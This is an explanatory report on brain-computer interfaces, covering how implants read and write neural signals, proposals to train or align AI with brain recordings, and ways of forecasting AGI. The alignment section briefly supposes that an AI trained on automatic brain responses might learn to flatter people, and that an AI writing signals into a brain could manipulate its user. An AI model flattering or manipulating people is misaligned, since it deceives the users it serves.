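To write information to the brain rather than read from it, an interface starts with a camera or touch sensor that collects the information. A program called an encoder determines which electrodes to activate and how strongly. A stimulator then sends pulses of current through those electrodes to make nearby neurons fire, and the rest of the brain has to interpret that activity.

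Writing information into the brain is harder than reading it out. A decoder can use any signal that reliably accompanies the intended word, even if it records only a few hundred of the neurons involved. An encoder has to create activity that the brain will understand, and nobody knows which pattern across thousands of neurons would make a person see a cup. An encoder is also harder to train. When researchers show someone a sentence to say, they already know the right answer, so they can correct the decoder automatically. To correct an encoder, they have to ask the person what they saw or felt after each attempt.

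Electric current is also imprecise. In experiments since the 1960s, the distance *r* at which a pulse of current *I* can make neurons fire has roughly followed:

*r* = √(*I* / *k*)

With a typical *k* of 1,300 microamps per square millimetre, a pulse of 10 microamps reaches about 0.09 millimetres. If a cubic millimetre of cortex holds 30,000 neurons, about 85 lie within that range. Quadrupling the current doubles the distance and brings about 680 neurons within range. The pulse won't activate all of them, but it will activate some cells much further away, because it easily excites nerve fibres that pass the electrode. Researchers can control selected neurons in mice much more precisely with light, but they first have to add a gene that makes the neurons light-sensitive.

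Stimulation also interferes with recording. The pulses are thousands of times stronger than the neural spikes, so a device that stimulates and records at once has to remove its own pulses from the recording or pause recording until they fade.

The most successful devices for writing to the nervous system work where nerves are arranged in an orderly way or the signal is simple. A cochlear implant can convey speech with about 20 electrodes because the inner ear is arranged by pitch. Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease controls symptoms without conveying information to the patient. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay published by MIT, describes how it tracks a rhythm in the patient's brain and adjusts the current in less than 10 milliseconds.

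Even crude sensations can be useful. Flesher and colleagues (2021) worked with a paralyzed man who controlled a robotic arm through an implant. When the arm touching an object also triggered brain stimulation that he felt in his own hand, his median time to grasp and move the object fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds.

The best recent results in restoring sight come from implants in the eye. Holz and colleagues (2025) placed a chip with 378 light-sensitive pixels under the retinas of 38 people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to the chip as infrared light. Of the 32 people tested after a year, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before. The trial measured sharpness of vision, not information rate. The chip depends on surviving retinal cells to turn its pulses into signals the brain can already interpret.

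An implant in the visual cortex could help people whose eyes or optic nerves no longer work, but it can't use the retina's processing. Fernández and colleagues (2021) implanted 96 electrodes in a blind woman's visual cortex for six months, and she could recognize simple shapes and some letters. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* mentions a blind cat as the only recipient of its sight implant and lists the sight trial as upcoming.

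### Heat, scarring and device lifetime

More electrodes need more power, which ends up as heat. Safety standards generally limit the surface of an implant to 2°C above body temperature. If each measurement takes 16 bits, the 256 electrodes implanted in the man with ALS produce about 123 million bits a second. A million electrodes would produce 480 billion bits a second, far too much for a small implant to transmit by radio without overheating.

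An implant can save power by counting spikes itself and sending only the counts. In the ALS system, counting reduces the number of values 300-fold, but it also discards detail that a better decoder might have used. The man's implant avoids this problem by sending its signals through wires in his skin to four computers on a cart. The computers can use as much power as they need, but he can't take the system out of the house.

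Electrodes also damage the tissue they record from. The brain moves slightly with every heartbeat and breath, so stiff electrodes rub against it and scar tissue forms around them. Despite this, Card and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the electrodes in most arrays still detected spikes after 19 months.

Neuralink chose flexible threads partly to reduce this damage, but most of them pulled out of its first participant's brain within weeks of the operation in 2024. The company then improved the software that processed the remaining signals, which made his cursor control faster than it had been before the threads came out.

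Academic trials provide the longest safety record. Rubin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 14 people who had lived with implants for a combined 12,203 days, or about 33 years. They counted 68 adverse events related to the device, six of them serious, but no brain infections and no deaths caused by the implant. These results are encouraging for people with severe paralysis, but a healthy 25-year-old might need a device for 60 years and would face more surgery each time it wore out or became obsolete.

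### Drifting signals and differences between brains

An electrode that moves by a few hundredths of a millimetre may lose one neuron and pick up another. The brain's activity also changes with tiredness, practice and mood. A decoder that worked well on Monday can therefore make more mistakes by Friday, and the user has to stop and recalibrate it.

The man with ALS needed an average of 17 minutes a day to calibrate his cursor until a new decoder cut this to 9. His speech decoder mostly recalibrated itself as he talked, training on about two thirds of his new sentences and using the rest to check whether each change had helped. This approach suits speech because a language model can usually identify the intended sentence, whereas a cursor decoder has no equivalent check on where the user meant to go.

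To find patterns that drift less, Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' brain recordings, without labels for what they were doing. Some decoders then worked for weeks instead of days, and some users needed ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day.

Electrodes on the surface of the brain record the combined activity of many neurons, so losing the signal from a few neurons matters less. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, a person with ALS used six spoken commands for three months without recalibration, with a median accuracy of about 91 per cent. But a choice among six commands carries at most 2.6 bits, compared with up to 17 bits for a choice among 125,000 words.

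Decoders also have to adapt to each person, because no two implants record from the same cells. Even the two sides of one brain can differ. In the typist's right hemisphere, activity varied mainly with which hand he was trying to move, while in his left hemisphere it varied mainly with the finger and gesture.

Training on many brains can still help. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) describes a model trained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and people, which improved decoding on eight tasks. The advantage disappeared once a task had about an hour and a half of its own data, so shared training shortens set-up but hasn't raised the final speed or accuracy. Set-up was already fairly short for the man with ALS, whose decoder reached 90 per cent accuracy with the full vocabulary on the second day, after less than two hours of training data (*An accurate and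 rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*).

### Can an interface avoid brain surgery?

To fit a Neuralink implant, a surgeon removes a disc of skull and a robot sews the implant's threads into the cortex, as Ashlee Vance describes in a *LIFE* profile of the first recipient. Several companies hope to get useful signals with less damage.

Precision Neuroscience slides a thin film with 1,024 electrodes through a narrow slit in the skull and lays it on the brain. The film doesn't penetrate the tissue, so it picks up signals from groups of neurons better than from single cells. In 2025 US regulators cleared it for up to 30 days of use, which is too short to show how well it would work as a permanent implant.

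Synchron's implant doesn't require opening the skull. Doctors push a mesh tube with 16 electrodes up through the jugular vein until it rests in a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. In a US trial with six participants, the company reported no deaths or permanent disability caused by the device over a year. The vessel wall and the small number of electrodes limit what the device can pick up, and blood vessels also restrict where doctors can put the electrodes. Paradromics, a competitor, says its own benchmark rate is 100 to 200 times Synchron's, which would put Synchron's at 1 or 2 bits a second.

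Ultrasound can reach deep into the brain, but the skull weakens and distorts it. Ultrasound imaging normally detects changes in blood flow, which follow neural activity by a second or more. A person makes about ten speech sounds a second, so blood flow is too slow to separate them. Merge Labs plans to add proteins meant to give a more direct signal, but it has published no human results to compare with those of the implants.

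Subsense, another start-up, is developing charged nanoparticles that a person would inhale through the nose. A cap with magnetic coils would then use them to read or stimulate neurons. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that the company was still experimenting on mice and that the cap it showed was a mock-up.

So far, methods that don't penetrate the brain carry much less information than those that do. Ultrasound and nanoparticles might eventually change that, but the evidence for both is much more preliminary than the evidence for implants.

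### How many neurons would be enough?

Stevenson and Kording (2011) reviewed five decades of experiments and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. At that rate, going from 1,000 neurons to the roughly 86 billion in the human brain would take about 26.4 doublings, or some 195 years.

Electrode counts in human implants have grown slightly faster. The first person in the BrainGate trials, the academic programme that includes the man with ALS and the typist, received 96 electrodes in 2004. Neuralink's first participant received 1,024 in 2024. That is one doubling every 5.9 years, which would shorten the wait to about 155 years. However, electrodes are easier to add than usable neurons.

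Other trends give very different estimates. In 2021 researchers used a microscope to record about a million neurons in a mouse, a thousand times the starting point above. But the method needs genetically modified neurons and a window in the skull, and it is too slow to catch individual spikes. Neuralink said in 2025 that it aimed to put more than 25,000 electrodes in an implant by 2028, which would require doubling the number about every ten months. A company's target is weak evidence of a trend, but a few successful generations of hardware would make the 155-year estimate obsolete.

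The human results suggest that an interface doesn't have to record every neuron, so the wait may not matter. With 256 electrodes, a decoder could identify nearly every prompted word from a vocabulary of 125,000. Many neurons carry overlapping information, so each additional neuron recorded tends to add less new information.

A simple model illustrates this. Suppose *n* neurons all respond to the same intended movement. Each has noise with a variance of 1, and the noise in any two has a correlation of *ρ*. Averaging their signals leaves noise with a variance of:

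*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*

If each neuron's noise has a variance of 1 and the noise in any two neurons has a correlation of 0.1, averaging ten neurons reduces the variance to 0.19. Averaging 100 reduces it to 0.109, and averaging 1,000 reduces it to 0.101. The first tenfold increase in neurons removes 43 per cent of the variance, but the second removes only 7 per cent of what is left, and adding more neurons can never bring it below 0.1.

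Neurons that respond to different things add more information than neurons that respond to similar things. When Hashimoto and colleagues tried to identify which of the 30 finger gestures the typist was attempting, they got the best results by combining all six arrays from both sides of his brain. Spreading electrodes across more areas may therefore help more than packing them into one. Writing a detailed image into the brain could need far more electrodes than reading speech, because the encoder has to supply the detail itself, while a speech decoder can use a language model to fill in gaps.

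### What augmentation would need

The best implants restore communication by reading commands that the brain is already sending towards the muscles. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* compares this to "restoring a broken wire between intention and action". In a healthy person, whose connection is intact, reading the same commands in the motor cortex would save only a fraction of a second of muscle movement, and a microphone already picks up the resulting speech at 160 words a minute.

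To be useful to healthy people, an interface would have to read something they can't already express quickly, and imagined speech is the obvious candidate. Paradromics says it has found distinct patterns for imagined and attempted speech in its first participant. Kunz and colleagues (2025) decoded imagined sentences from people with paralysis using a vocabulary of 125,000 words, but about a quarter of the words were wrong even in the best case. The signals for imagined speech resembled those for attempted speech but were weaker.

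A healthy user would also need to keep using their hands and voice. People with paralysis can devote the motor cortex to the interface without causing unwanted movements, but a healthy person would have to produce a separate signal while the same area controlled their body. Few of the trials above test whether anyone can do that for long.

The interface let the man with ALS communicate about eight times as fast as he had with an interpreter, so 20 minutes of daily set-up and wires through his skin were worth it to him. For a healthy person who speaks at 160 words a minute, Neuralink's 75 words a minute would be less than half as fast as speaking.

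## Can brain recordings make AI systems more capable?

Under the brain-data claim, a brain-computer interface only supplies recordings, and the AI remains a separate machine. Researchers have proposed training models to predict the recordings, using the recordings as a reward signal, or using them to guide the design of AI systems.

Most experiments so far have used recording methods that don't require surgery. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow throughout the brain, typically producing an image every two seconds while the person lies still in a scanner. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is much faster than fMRI but can't show precisely where in the brain the activity comes from.

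### What a recording would have to add

In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) argues that writing and speech reveal only a small part of what happens in the brain. If someone hesitates between two words, the text contains only the one they chose. Their brain activity might also show how confident they were and which alternatives they considered. Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, thinks AI models could learn from this information.

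The research roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that brain data is useful when it costs less than behavioural data or provides information that behavioural data can't. Donoso adopts this test.

However, researchers can learn a great deal from behaviour by asking people how confident they are, timing their answers or tracking their eyes. *WBE and DRL*, an essay on imitation learning, gives the example of training a network on where people look while driving, so that it doesn't have to learn from scratch which parts of a scene matter. To add anything, a brain signal would have to contain information that all these methods miss, and a decoder would have to recover it from a noisy recording.

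Brain signals are also ambiguous. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, is associated with expected reward, but also with novelty, effort and the discovery that a new rule works. Strong activity there while someone reads an AI's answer could mean that the answer is good or just that it is unusual.

Donoso is right that any human ability that AI lacks must exist somewhere in the brain, but a recording may not capture it. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage. People form lasting memories largely by changing the connections between neurons, and neither fMRI nor EEG measures those changes.

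### Training models to predict brain activity

In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) applied "brain-tuning" to three small speech models that had already completed their usual training. Each model had about 90 million parameters.

1. Eight people listened to 6.4 hours of stories in a scanner.
2. A program matched each brain image with the audio that came shortly before it, because blood flow lags behind neural activity.
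3. The speech model processed the audio, and an added layer predicted activity at 30,000 to 50,000 points in the listener's brain.
4. Training adjusted the model to reduce the errors in these predictions.
5. The researchers replaced the added layer and tested the model on other tasks.

They tuned a separate copy of each model for each listener. The tuned models did better on nearly every task, including recognizing spoken commands and working out what a speaker wanted, such as an alarm set for eight o'clock. Only the results for recognizing emotions were mixed.

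Some of the controls were strong evidence that the improvement came from the brain activity itself. Tuning on brain images that didn't match the audio made the models worse, and further training on the stories alone had almost no effect.

A stricter comparison tuned speech models with internal representations of the same stories from Llama 2, a language model, instead of brain images. These models did slightly better than brain-tuned ones at identifying the speech sounds in a clip and distinguishing three types of test sentence, the two tasks where brain-tuning had helped most. Neither task obviously requires understanding. Brain-tuning helped with a wider range of tasks than tuning with Llama 2 did, but its benefit shrank as the speech models got larger.

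A follow-up, *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025), trained one speech model on brain scans of three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories. Performance on the same two tasks rose with the amount of data until, with about 48 hours of scans, it roughly matched the result of tuning with Llama 2, an existing text model. The method was more useful for neuroscience, because the tuned models needed only a fifth as much data to predict a new person's brain activity as accurately as before tuning.

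Text models may benefit too. In *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models*, Negi, Oota and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on brain recordings of bilingual people (six, according to Donoso) reading stories in English and Chinese. The tuned models outperformed the untuned ones on most language tasks, even in languages the readers didn't know well. But an untuned model is easier to beat than one tuned with help from a stronger text model.

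Another project, *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, tried to improve language models' moral reasoning with fMRI data and got inconclusive results.

These experiments don't show whether brain-tuning would help the best AI systems of late 2026. Speech models still had things to learn about meaning that larger text models had already learned from text. Donoso suggests using a model that predicts brain activity to generate cheaper, artificial recordings, but these would contain no information about the brain beyond what the model had already learned from real ones.

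### Using brain signals as a reward

When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response within a fraction of a second. EEG can detect this error response without the person pressing a button, and a training program can turn it into a reward.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) used EEG recordings to help train a simulated robot arm to move a can past four obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability *p* that a two-second stretch of EEG contained an error response. The program set a reward of 1 − *p*, so a *p* of 0.8 earned 0.2. It combined this with rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

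In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts with the EEG reward. It never succeeded with the ordinary rewards alone, but reached 54 per cent when engineers also rewarded it for staying close to an ideal path. The decoder was right 70 to 90 per cent of the time for most people, so even fairly unreliable feedback was useful.

However, the EEG came from 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment. They never saw the simulated arm, so they could not have judged its movements. A program presumably chose when to replay an error response, so it must already have had a way to detect errors. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from feedback as noisy as EEG, but not that the EEG added any new information. Kim also didn't compare EEG with button presses, the obvious alternative.

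*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) describes using a person's EEG to help improve AI-generated pictures. People's ratings rose steadily over five rounds. In one example, the first picture failed to show the seven ice cubes and three coins requested, but the final one did. If the EEG shows only that a picture needs more work, the person could indicate that with a click instead.

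Donoso proposes adding brain signals to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. The training program would maximize:

*r* + *αB* − *βD*

*r* is the reward predicted from people's ratings, *B* is a brain signal related to how much someone values the answer, and *D* measures how far the model has drifted from its earlier behaviour. The constants *α* and *β* set the weight of the last two terms. Suppose two answers are both rated 4, but *B* is 0.5 for one and −0.5 for the other. With *α* = 0.2 and equal drift, the first answer scores 0.2 points higher. Adding *B* helps only if it reflects a real difference in quality that the rater failed to express.

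Donoso also suggests recording people as they reason and penalizing steps that seem to make them doubtful. But hard problems can take days, far longer than a scanning session, and human doubt may be a poor guide for an AI that reasons better than people do.

### How much is an hour of recording worth?

An error detector gives a yes-or-no answer. If errors and correct actions are equally common, and the detector is right with probability *q* in both cases, each answer carries:

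1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) bits

A detector with 50 per cent accuracy supplies no information, because its output is no better than chance. At 80 per cent, typical of Kim's decoder, it supplies 0.28 bits. A person who presses the right button 99 per cent of the time supplies 0.92 bits, over three times as much.

| An hour of feedback | Assumed pace | Information |
|---|---|---|
| EEG error responses, 80% accurate | One action every 5 seconds | About 200 bits |
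| Button presses, 99% accurate | One action every 5 seconds | About 660 bits |
| Choosing the better of two answers | One choice a minute | At most 60 bits |
| Written corrections | 40 words a minute | About 12,000 bits |

EEG could still be worthwhile if people can watch a robot for longer than they can keep pressing buttons, or if they need their hands for something else. But when people judge written answers, a short explanation of what is wrong contains far more information than a yes or no.

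An hour of fMRI produces far more data. It yields about 1,800 images, which contain 54 to 90 million numbers at the points that Moussa and colleagues used. But nearby points and successive images are similar, and much of the variation is noise, so the count is a poor guide to how much a model can learn.

fMRI is also expensive. If an hour in a scanner costs $500, the 48 hours in the follow-up experiment would cost about $24,000. The same money would pay for 1,200 hours of ratings at $20 an hour. Researchers can reuse public recordings, though, and Donoso expects future discoveries to reveal new signals in old data.

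EEG is cheap enough to add to the rating sessions that AI companies already run, so Donoso argues that only the extra cost should count. A fair trial would give one group of raters EEG headsets and spend the same amount on a second group, perhaps by paying them to rate more answers and state how confident they are. If the first group's data produced a better model, the brain signals would have added information that the second group's feedback lacked.

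### Copying the brain's design

AI researchers have borrowed ideas from the brain before, as with convolutional networks. To borrow more, they would have to measure how neurons connect or how those connections change with learning, identify a useful principle and build it into an artificial network. They would then need to compare that network with an ordinary one that had the same data and computing power.

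Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) replaced the first layer of image-recognition networks with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, based on measurements from earlier studies of monkeys. The new networks were much more accurate on images altered to fool them but slightly less accurate on ordinary images. Some of the benefit came from random noise in the brain-like layer, which engineers can add without brain data.

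Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network with the same connections as a map of a fruit fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion. The network predicted the responses of many real neurons. This is good evidence that wiring helps explain how a fly sees, but it doesn't show that the design would improve AI.

Better brain-computer interfaces would contribute little to this kind of work. Detailed wiring maps come from slicing preserved brains and photographing the slices with an electron microscope, not from recording a living person. An implant could help researchers study how brain activity changes during learning, but they would have to infer the learning rule from a tiny sample of neurons.

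The methods described here use brain data only to train or design an ordinary AI system. Whole-brain emulation would go much further, copying a particular brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce its workings.

### Could brain data help align AI?

Some researchers want brain data mainly for alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* argues that text and images represent only a tiny fraction of people's intentions, thoughts and values. One workshop proposal is to search a huge collection of brain recordings for patterns that represent human values, then use them to steer a model's internal activity.

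Thorsten Zander, co-founder of Zander Labs, makes a similar case in the podcast *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals*. He coined the term "passive brain-computer interface" for a device that detects a user's mental state without the user deliberately sending a message.

Mineault and colleagues recommend that a national laboratory, non-profit or start-up develop the tools and data for such work. They expect this to help neuroscience even if the benefits for AI safety take longer, and they acknowledge that many of the approaches are still speculative.

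niplav points out that the brain may not store values in any one place, or clearly separate what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. If so, there may be no simple signal for an AI to copy.

Another weakness of error responses is that they occur only when a person notices a mistake. If an AI writes a program with a security flaw, a reviewer who misses the flaw will have no error response to it. Brain signals therefore can't solve the problem of supervising work that people don't understand.

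Donoso sees it as an advantage that some brain responses are automatic, but this could also make them a worse guide to what people want. Someone annoyed by honest criticism can still decide to rate it highly. A system trained on the annoyance might learn to flatter people.

niplav also worries that work on brain interfaces could take effort away from more promising research, such as studying how neural networks reach their answers. On the other hand, collecting training data requires only reading from the brain. It avoids the danger niplav sees in letting an AI write signals into someone's brain, which could make the person easier to manipulate.

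Privacy would still be a problem, because people can't edit their brain activity the way they edit their writing. Donoso says companies would need stronger consent procedures and clear rules about who owns the recordings. Someone who agrees to a recording today also can't know what future decoders will be able to find in it.

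## How do researchers estimate how hard these problems are?

Researchers have estimated how much work remains by polling experts, mapping which problems depend on which, comparing computers with brains, multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, and collecting forecasts of dates. Few of these methods measure difficulty directly. For example, a poll records what people believe, and a funder's list shows where someone thinks money would help. Most of the estimates are about AI in general, so readers have to infer what they imply about robot hands or brain implants.

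### Polls of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts when human-level AI might arrive and which approaches might contribute most to it. They described it as AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They invited 549 people and received 170 responses. The answers date from 2012 and 2013, although a copy of the paper appeared online in 2025. Respondents could choose several of 17 approaches, and the table gives the results for nine.

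| Approach | Share of respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Algorithms discovered by studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Methods completely unknown at the time | 32.5% |
| Whole-brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |

About 59 people chose embodied systems and 7 chose robotics. The questionnaire had no question about their reasons. However, an embodied system can exist in a simulation, and many respondents may have thought of robotics as a use for AI rather than a way to create it. The list had no option for brain-computer interfaces. The nearest options were whole-brain emulation and algorithms from neuroscience, and neither requires linking a living person to a computer.

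The results for whole-brain emulation depended heavily on who answered. Among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46 per cent chose it, while none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors did. About two thirds of all responses came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organized or hosted, so a different mix of respondents could have produced a very different total.

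Müller and Bostrom also wanted to know whether people who considered embodiment crucial expected human-level AI to take longer. They found no relevant link between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave.

In hindsight, the respondents did not predict the route especially well. Language models grew mainly out of neural networks, large datasets and faster hardware, each of which was chosen by fewer than 40 per cent of respondents. The fact that only 4.1 per cent chose robotics is therefore weak evidence that robotics won't matter.

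Later surveys are larger but reveal less about routes to general AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When they were asked about machines that could do every occupation, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2116.

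Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the two dates should be almost the same. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite the 69-year gap as a sign of how strongly wording affects the answers. "Every task" also includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery, so the 2047 date is not a forecast of AGI under a purely cognitive definition. Nobody can tell how many of the years before 2047 the respondents were allowing for progress in robotics.

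An earlier survey gives another reason for doubt. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the forecast date for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076 between 2016 and 2019. Over the same period, researchers predicted earlier dates for many individual milestones, such as an AI writing a bestselling novel. If researchers based their forecasts for human-level AI on the problems in its way, both sets of dates would normally move in the same direction.

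The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report in 2025 on 17 topics, including embodied AI, reasoning and agents (AAAI, 2025). A panel of 24 researchers led the work, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The panel also surveyed 475 people, two thirds of them academics. Of those who answered a question about AGI, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. This implies that current approaches lack something, though a body is only one possibility.

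The AAAI respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 36 per cent, or about 171 people, answered the questions for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. Questions about embodied AI probably attract people who work on it, and they are likely to think it important.

### Which problems hold up the others?

The 2009 workshop that discussed the coffee test also tried to draw up a roadmap to AGI. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) arranged the roadmap's milestones by how much human development each seemed to require. It used the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages, which run from an infant's first movements to an adolescent's abstract reasoning, and Lev Vygotsky's theory of how children learn from other people and their culture.

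Two of the milestones involve robots. In the preschool milestone, an AI learns by playing with blocks and balls and talking to people, either as a physical robot or as a character in a virtual world. The coffee test requires a physical robot. The other milestones include learning video games, reading, understanding stories and attending school. For the school milestone, hidden staff could recognize speech and gestures for the AI, so that researchers could work on reasoning without waiting for better perception.

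The map does not show how to get from one milestone to another, and human development turned out to be a poor guide to the order in which AI would reach them. Language models passed school and university exams while robots still struggled with chores that a ten-year-old can do.

*Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) reports that the workshop's organizers were disappointed. They had hoped to find a single route to AGI but found many possible routes, and nobody could tell at the outset which was easiest. Participants also tended to favour whichever roadmap suited the AI system they were already building.

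As an alternative, Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed four half-day sessions with 15 to 20 experts.

1. The experts identify the technologies behind current AI and what led to each one.
2. One group works forwards from today's technology while another works backwards from different visions of AGI.
3. Everyone connects the results with ribbons, votes on the most important items and looks for gaps.
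4. The experts add milestones that would mark progress along each path.

If an item is too vague, such as "better hands", the experts break it into smaller parts. This should let several routes appear on the same map. However, the paper's only example is generic and includes no actual technologies, so it doesn't show where robotics would go.

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) describes how experts can map research problems to find the most important ones. The experts draw an arrow from one problem to another if progress on the first would allow progress on the second. They then look for problems with many outgoing arrows and for bottlenecks that every path must pass through.

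Suppose a group of roboticists drew these arrows:

- durable touch sensors → noticing a slip
- durable touch sensors → finding objects by feel
- noticing a slip → correcting mistakes
- correcting mistakes → cooking a meal
- correcting mistakes → repairing an appliance
- finding objects by feel → repairing an appliance

Touch sensors have only two outgoing arrows, but following the arrows eventually leads to all five other problems. Better sensors would therefore be an early sign of wide progress. Touch sensors are also a bottleneck, because every path starts with them.

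In the Robot Olympics, robots without touch sensors judged forces by filming their own fingertips, which is a reason to add an arrow from "wrist camera" to "noticing a slip". That arrow would mean a robot could learn to cook without touch sensors, although it would still need them to find objects by feel.

The number of arrows also depends on how finely the group divides the problems. If it replaced "cooking a meal" with ten separate dishes, "correcting mistakes" would gain nine arrows without becoming more important. The experts must also agree whether an arrow means "helps" or "is necessary", because something that merely helps can't be a bottleneck.

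To try out the method, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts about the limits of machine learning, then drew the arrows themselves. They identified three abilities: forming abstract representations whose parts can be recombined, storing and reusing memories flexibly, and reasoning about things that can't be seen, such as intentions. None of these is a robotics milestone, which is unsurprising because the target was human-level performance on cognitive measures.

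Cremer and Whittlestone's choice of flexible memory does matter for robots. They thought it would let AI keep learning from new experience. GPT-5 could not do this, and Wang and Sun consider it necessary for embodied AGI, so flexible memory is a good candidate for a problem that software and robots share. Still, the map is only Cremer and Whittlestone's opinion, and they call it "far from definitive".

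### Brains and task lengths as yardsticks

Some forecasters estimate when computers will have enough power to match the brain. In 2020, a well-known model by Ajeya Cotra gave a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI. Sarma and colleagues report that the same kind of model gives a date of about 2030 with newer data on computing and algorithms. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them can move the forecast by decades.

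Such models are even less informative about robots, because faster chips don't make fingertip sensors last longer. Goldberg's 100,000-year estimate applies a similar benchmark to data and depends just as heavily on its assumptions.

The research group METR instead measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. The length at which AI succeeds half the time doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. This measure works fairly well for software, where longer tasks usually require more planning and error correction. It would be misleading for robots, because a long physical job can be very repetitive. One robot folded napkins for 24 hours, but no robot at the time could assemble IKEA furniture, which takes a person an hour or two.

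### Multiplying the odds of ten steps

Another approach is to list everything that has to happen and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used it to estimate the chance of AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. This is a much higher bar than matching people on cognitive tests. Each probability in their table assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

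| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| People find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| The cost of running AGI falls below $25 an hour for each human equivalent | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
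| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Uncertainty about the running cost lowers the total more than uncertainty about robots does. If the robot step were certain, the total would rise from 0.4 to about 0.7 per cent. If the running cost were certain to fall far enough, the total would rise to 2.5 per cent.

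Small changes to several estimates at once can greatly change the total. Suppose a more optimistic forecaster gave the first five steps probabilities of 90, 90, 60, 80 and 70 per cent, and a 70 per cent chance of avoiding all five derailments. The total would be about 19 per cent, nearly 50 times as high, although none of the individual estimates looks extreme.

The calculation also depends on how the steps are related. Suppose two steps each have a 40 per cent chance. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If one always brings the other with it, the chance of both is 40 per cent. The general rule is:

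P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did use this rule. They say, for example, that their 46 per cent for chips and electricity would be far lower if they hadn't assumed success in the earlier steps. Critics accepted the formula but doubted that anyone could picture the world after each success clearly enough to estimate the next probability. One pointed out that if chip production had already grown massively, it would probably depend less on Taiwan, so a war there would do less damage. Sanders, who works at OpenAI, called this a great criticism and agreed that their estimate might rely too much on where factories are today.

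Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from a depression rate of about 0.5 per cent a year, or 10 per cent over 20 years, and assumed that about half of severe depressions would cause a fatal delay. Another commenter similarly argued that an economy in which AI was already doing much of the work might be less likely to fall into a depression, and that investors might protect AI spending even if it did.

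Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected to treating the factors as separate hurdles, because good algorithms and cheap chips can each compensate for shortcomings in the other. He gave the example of five random quantities, each with an even chance of being above average. All five will be above average only 1 time in 32, but their sum will be above average half the time. If progress depends on the sum, multiplying the five chances gives far too low an estimate.

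Sanders replied that they had allowed for this by considering a wide range of computing needs. He also said that if the brain needed 10 to 100 times less computing power than they had assumed, the 16 per cent estimate would rise by 10 to 20 percentage points. That would bring the total to between 0.6 and 0.9 per cent, still below 1 per cent.

The robot step has the same problem. Christiano argued that the less capable an AI is, the better the robot it needs. A very powerful AI might manage with existing machines, while a weak one would need a body far better than a human's. The 60 per cent is therefore hard to interpret unless someone specifies how capable the AI controlling the robot will be.

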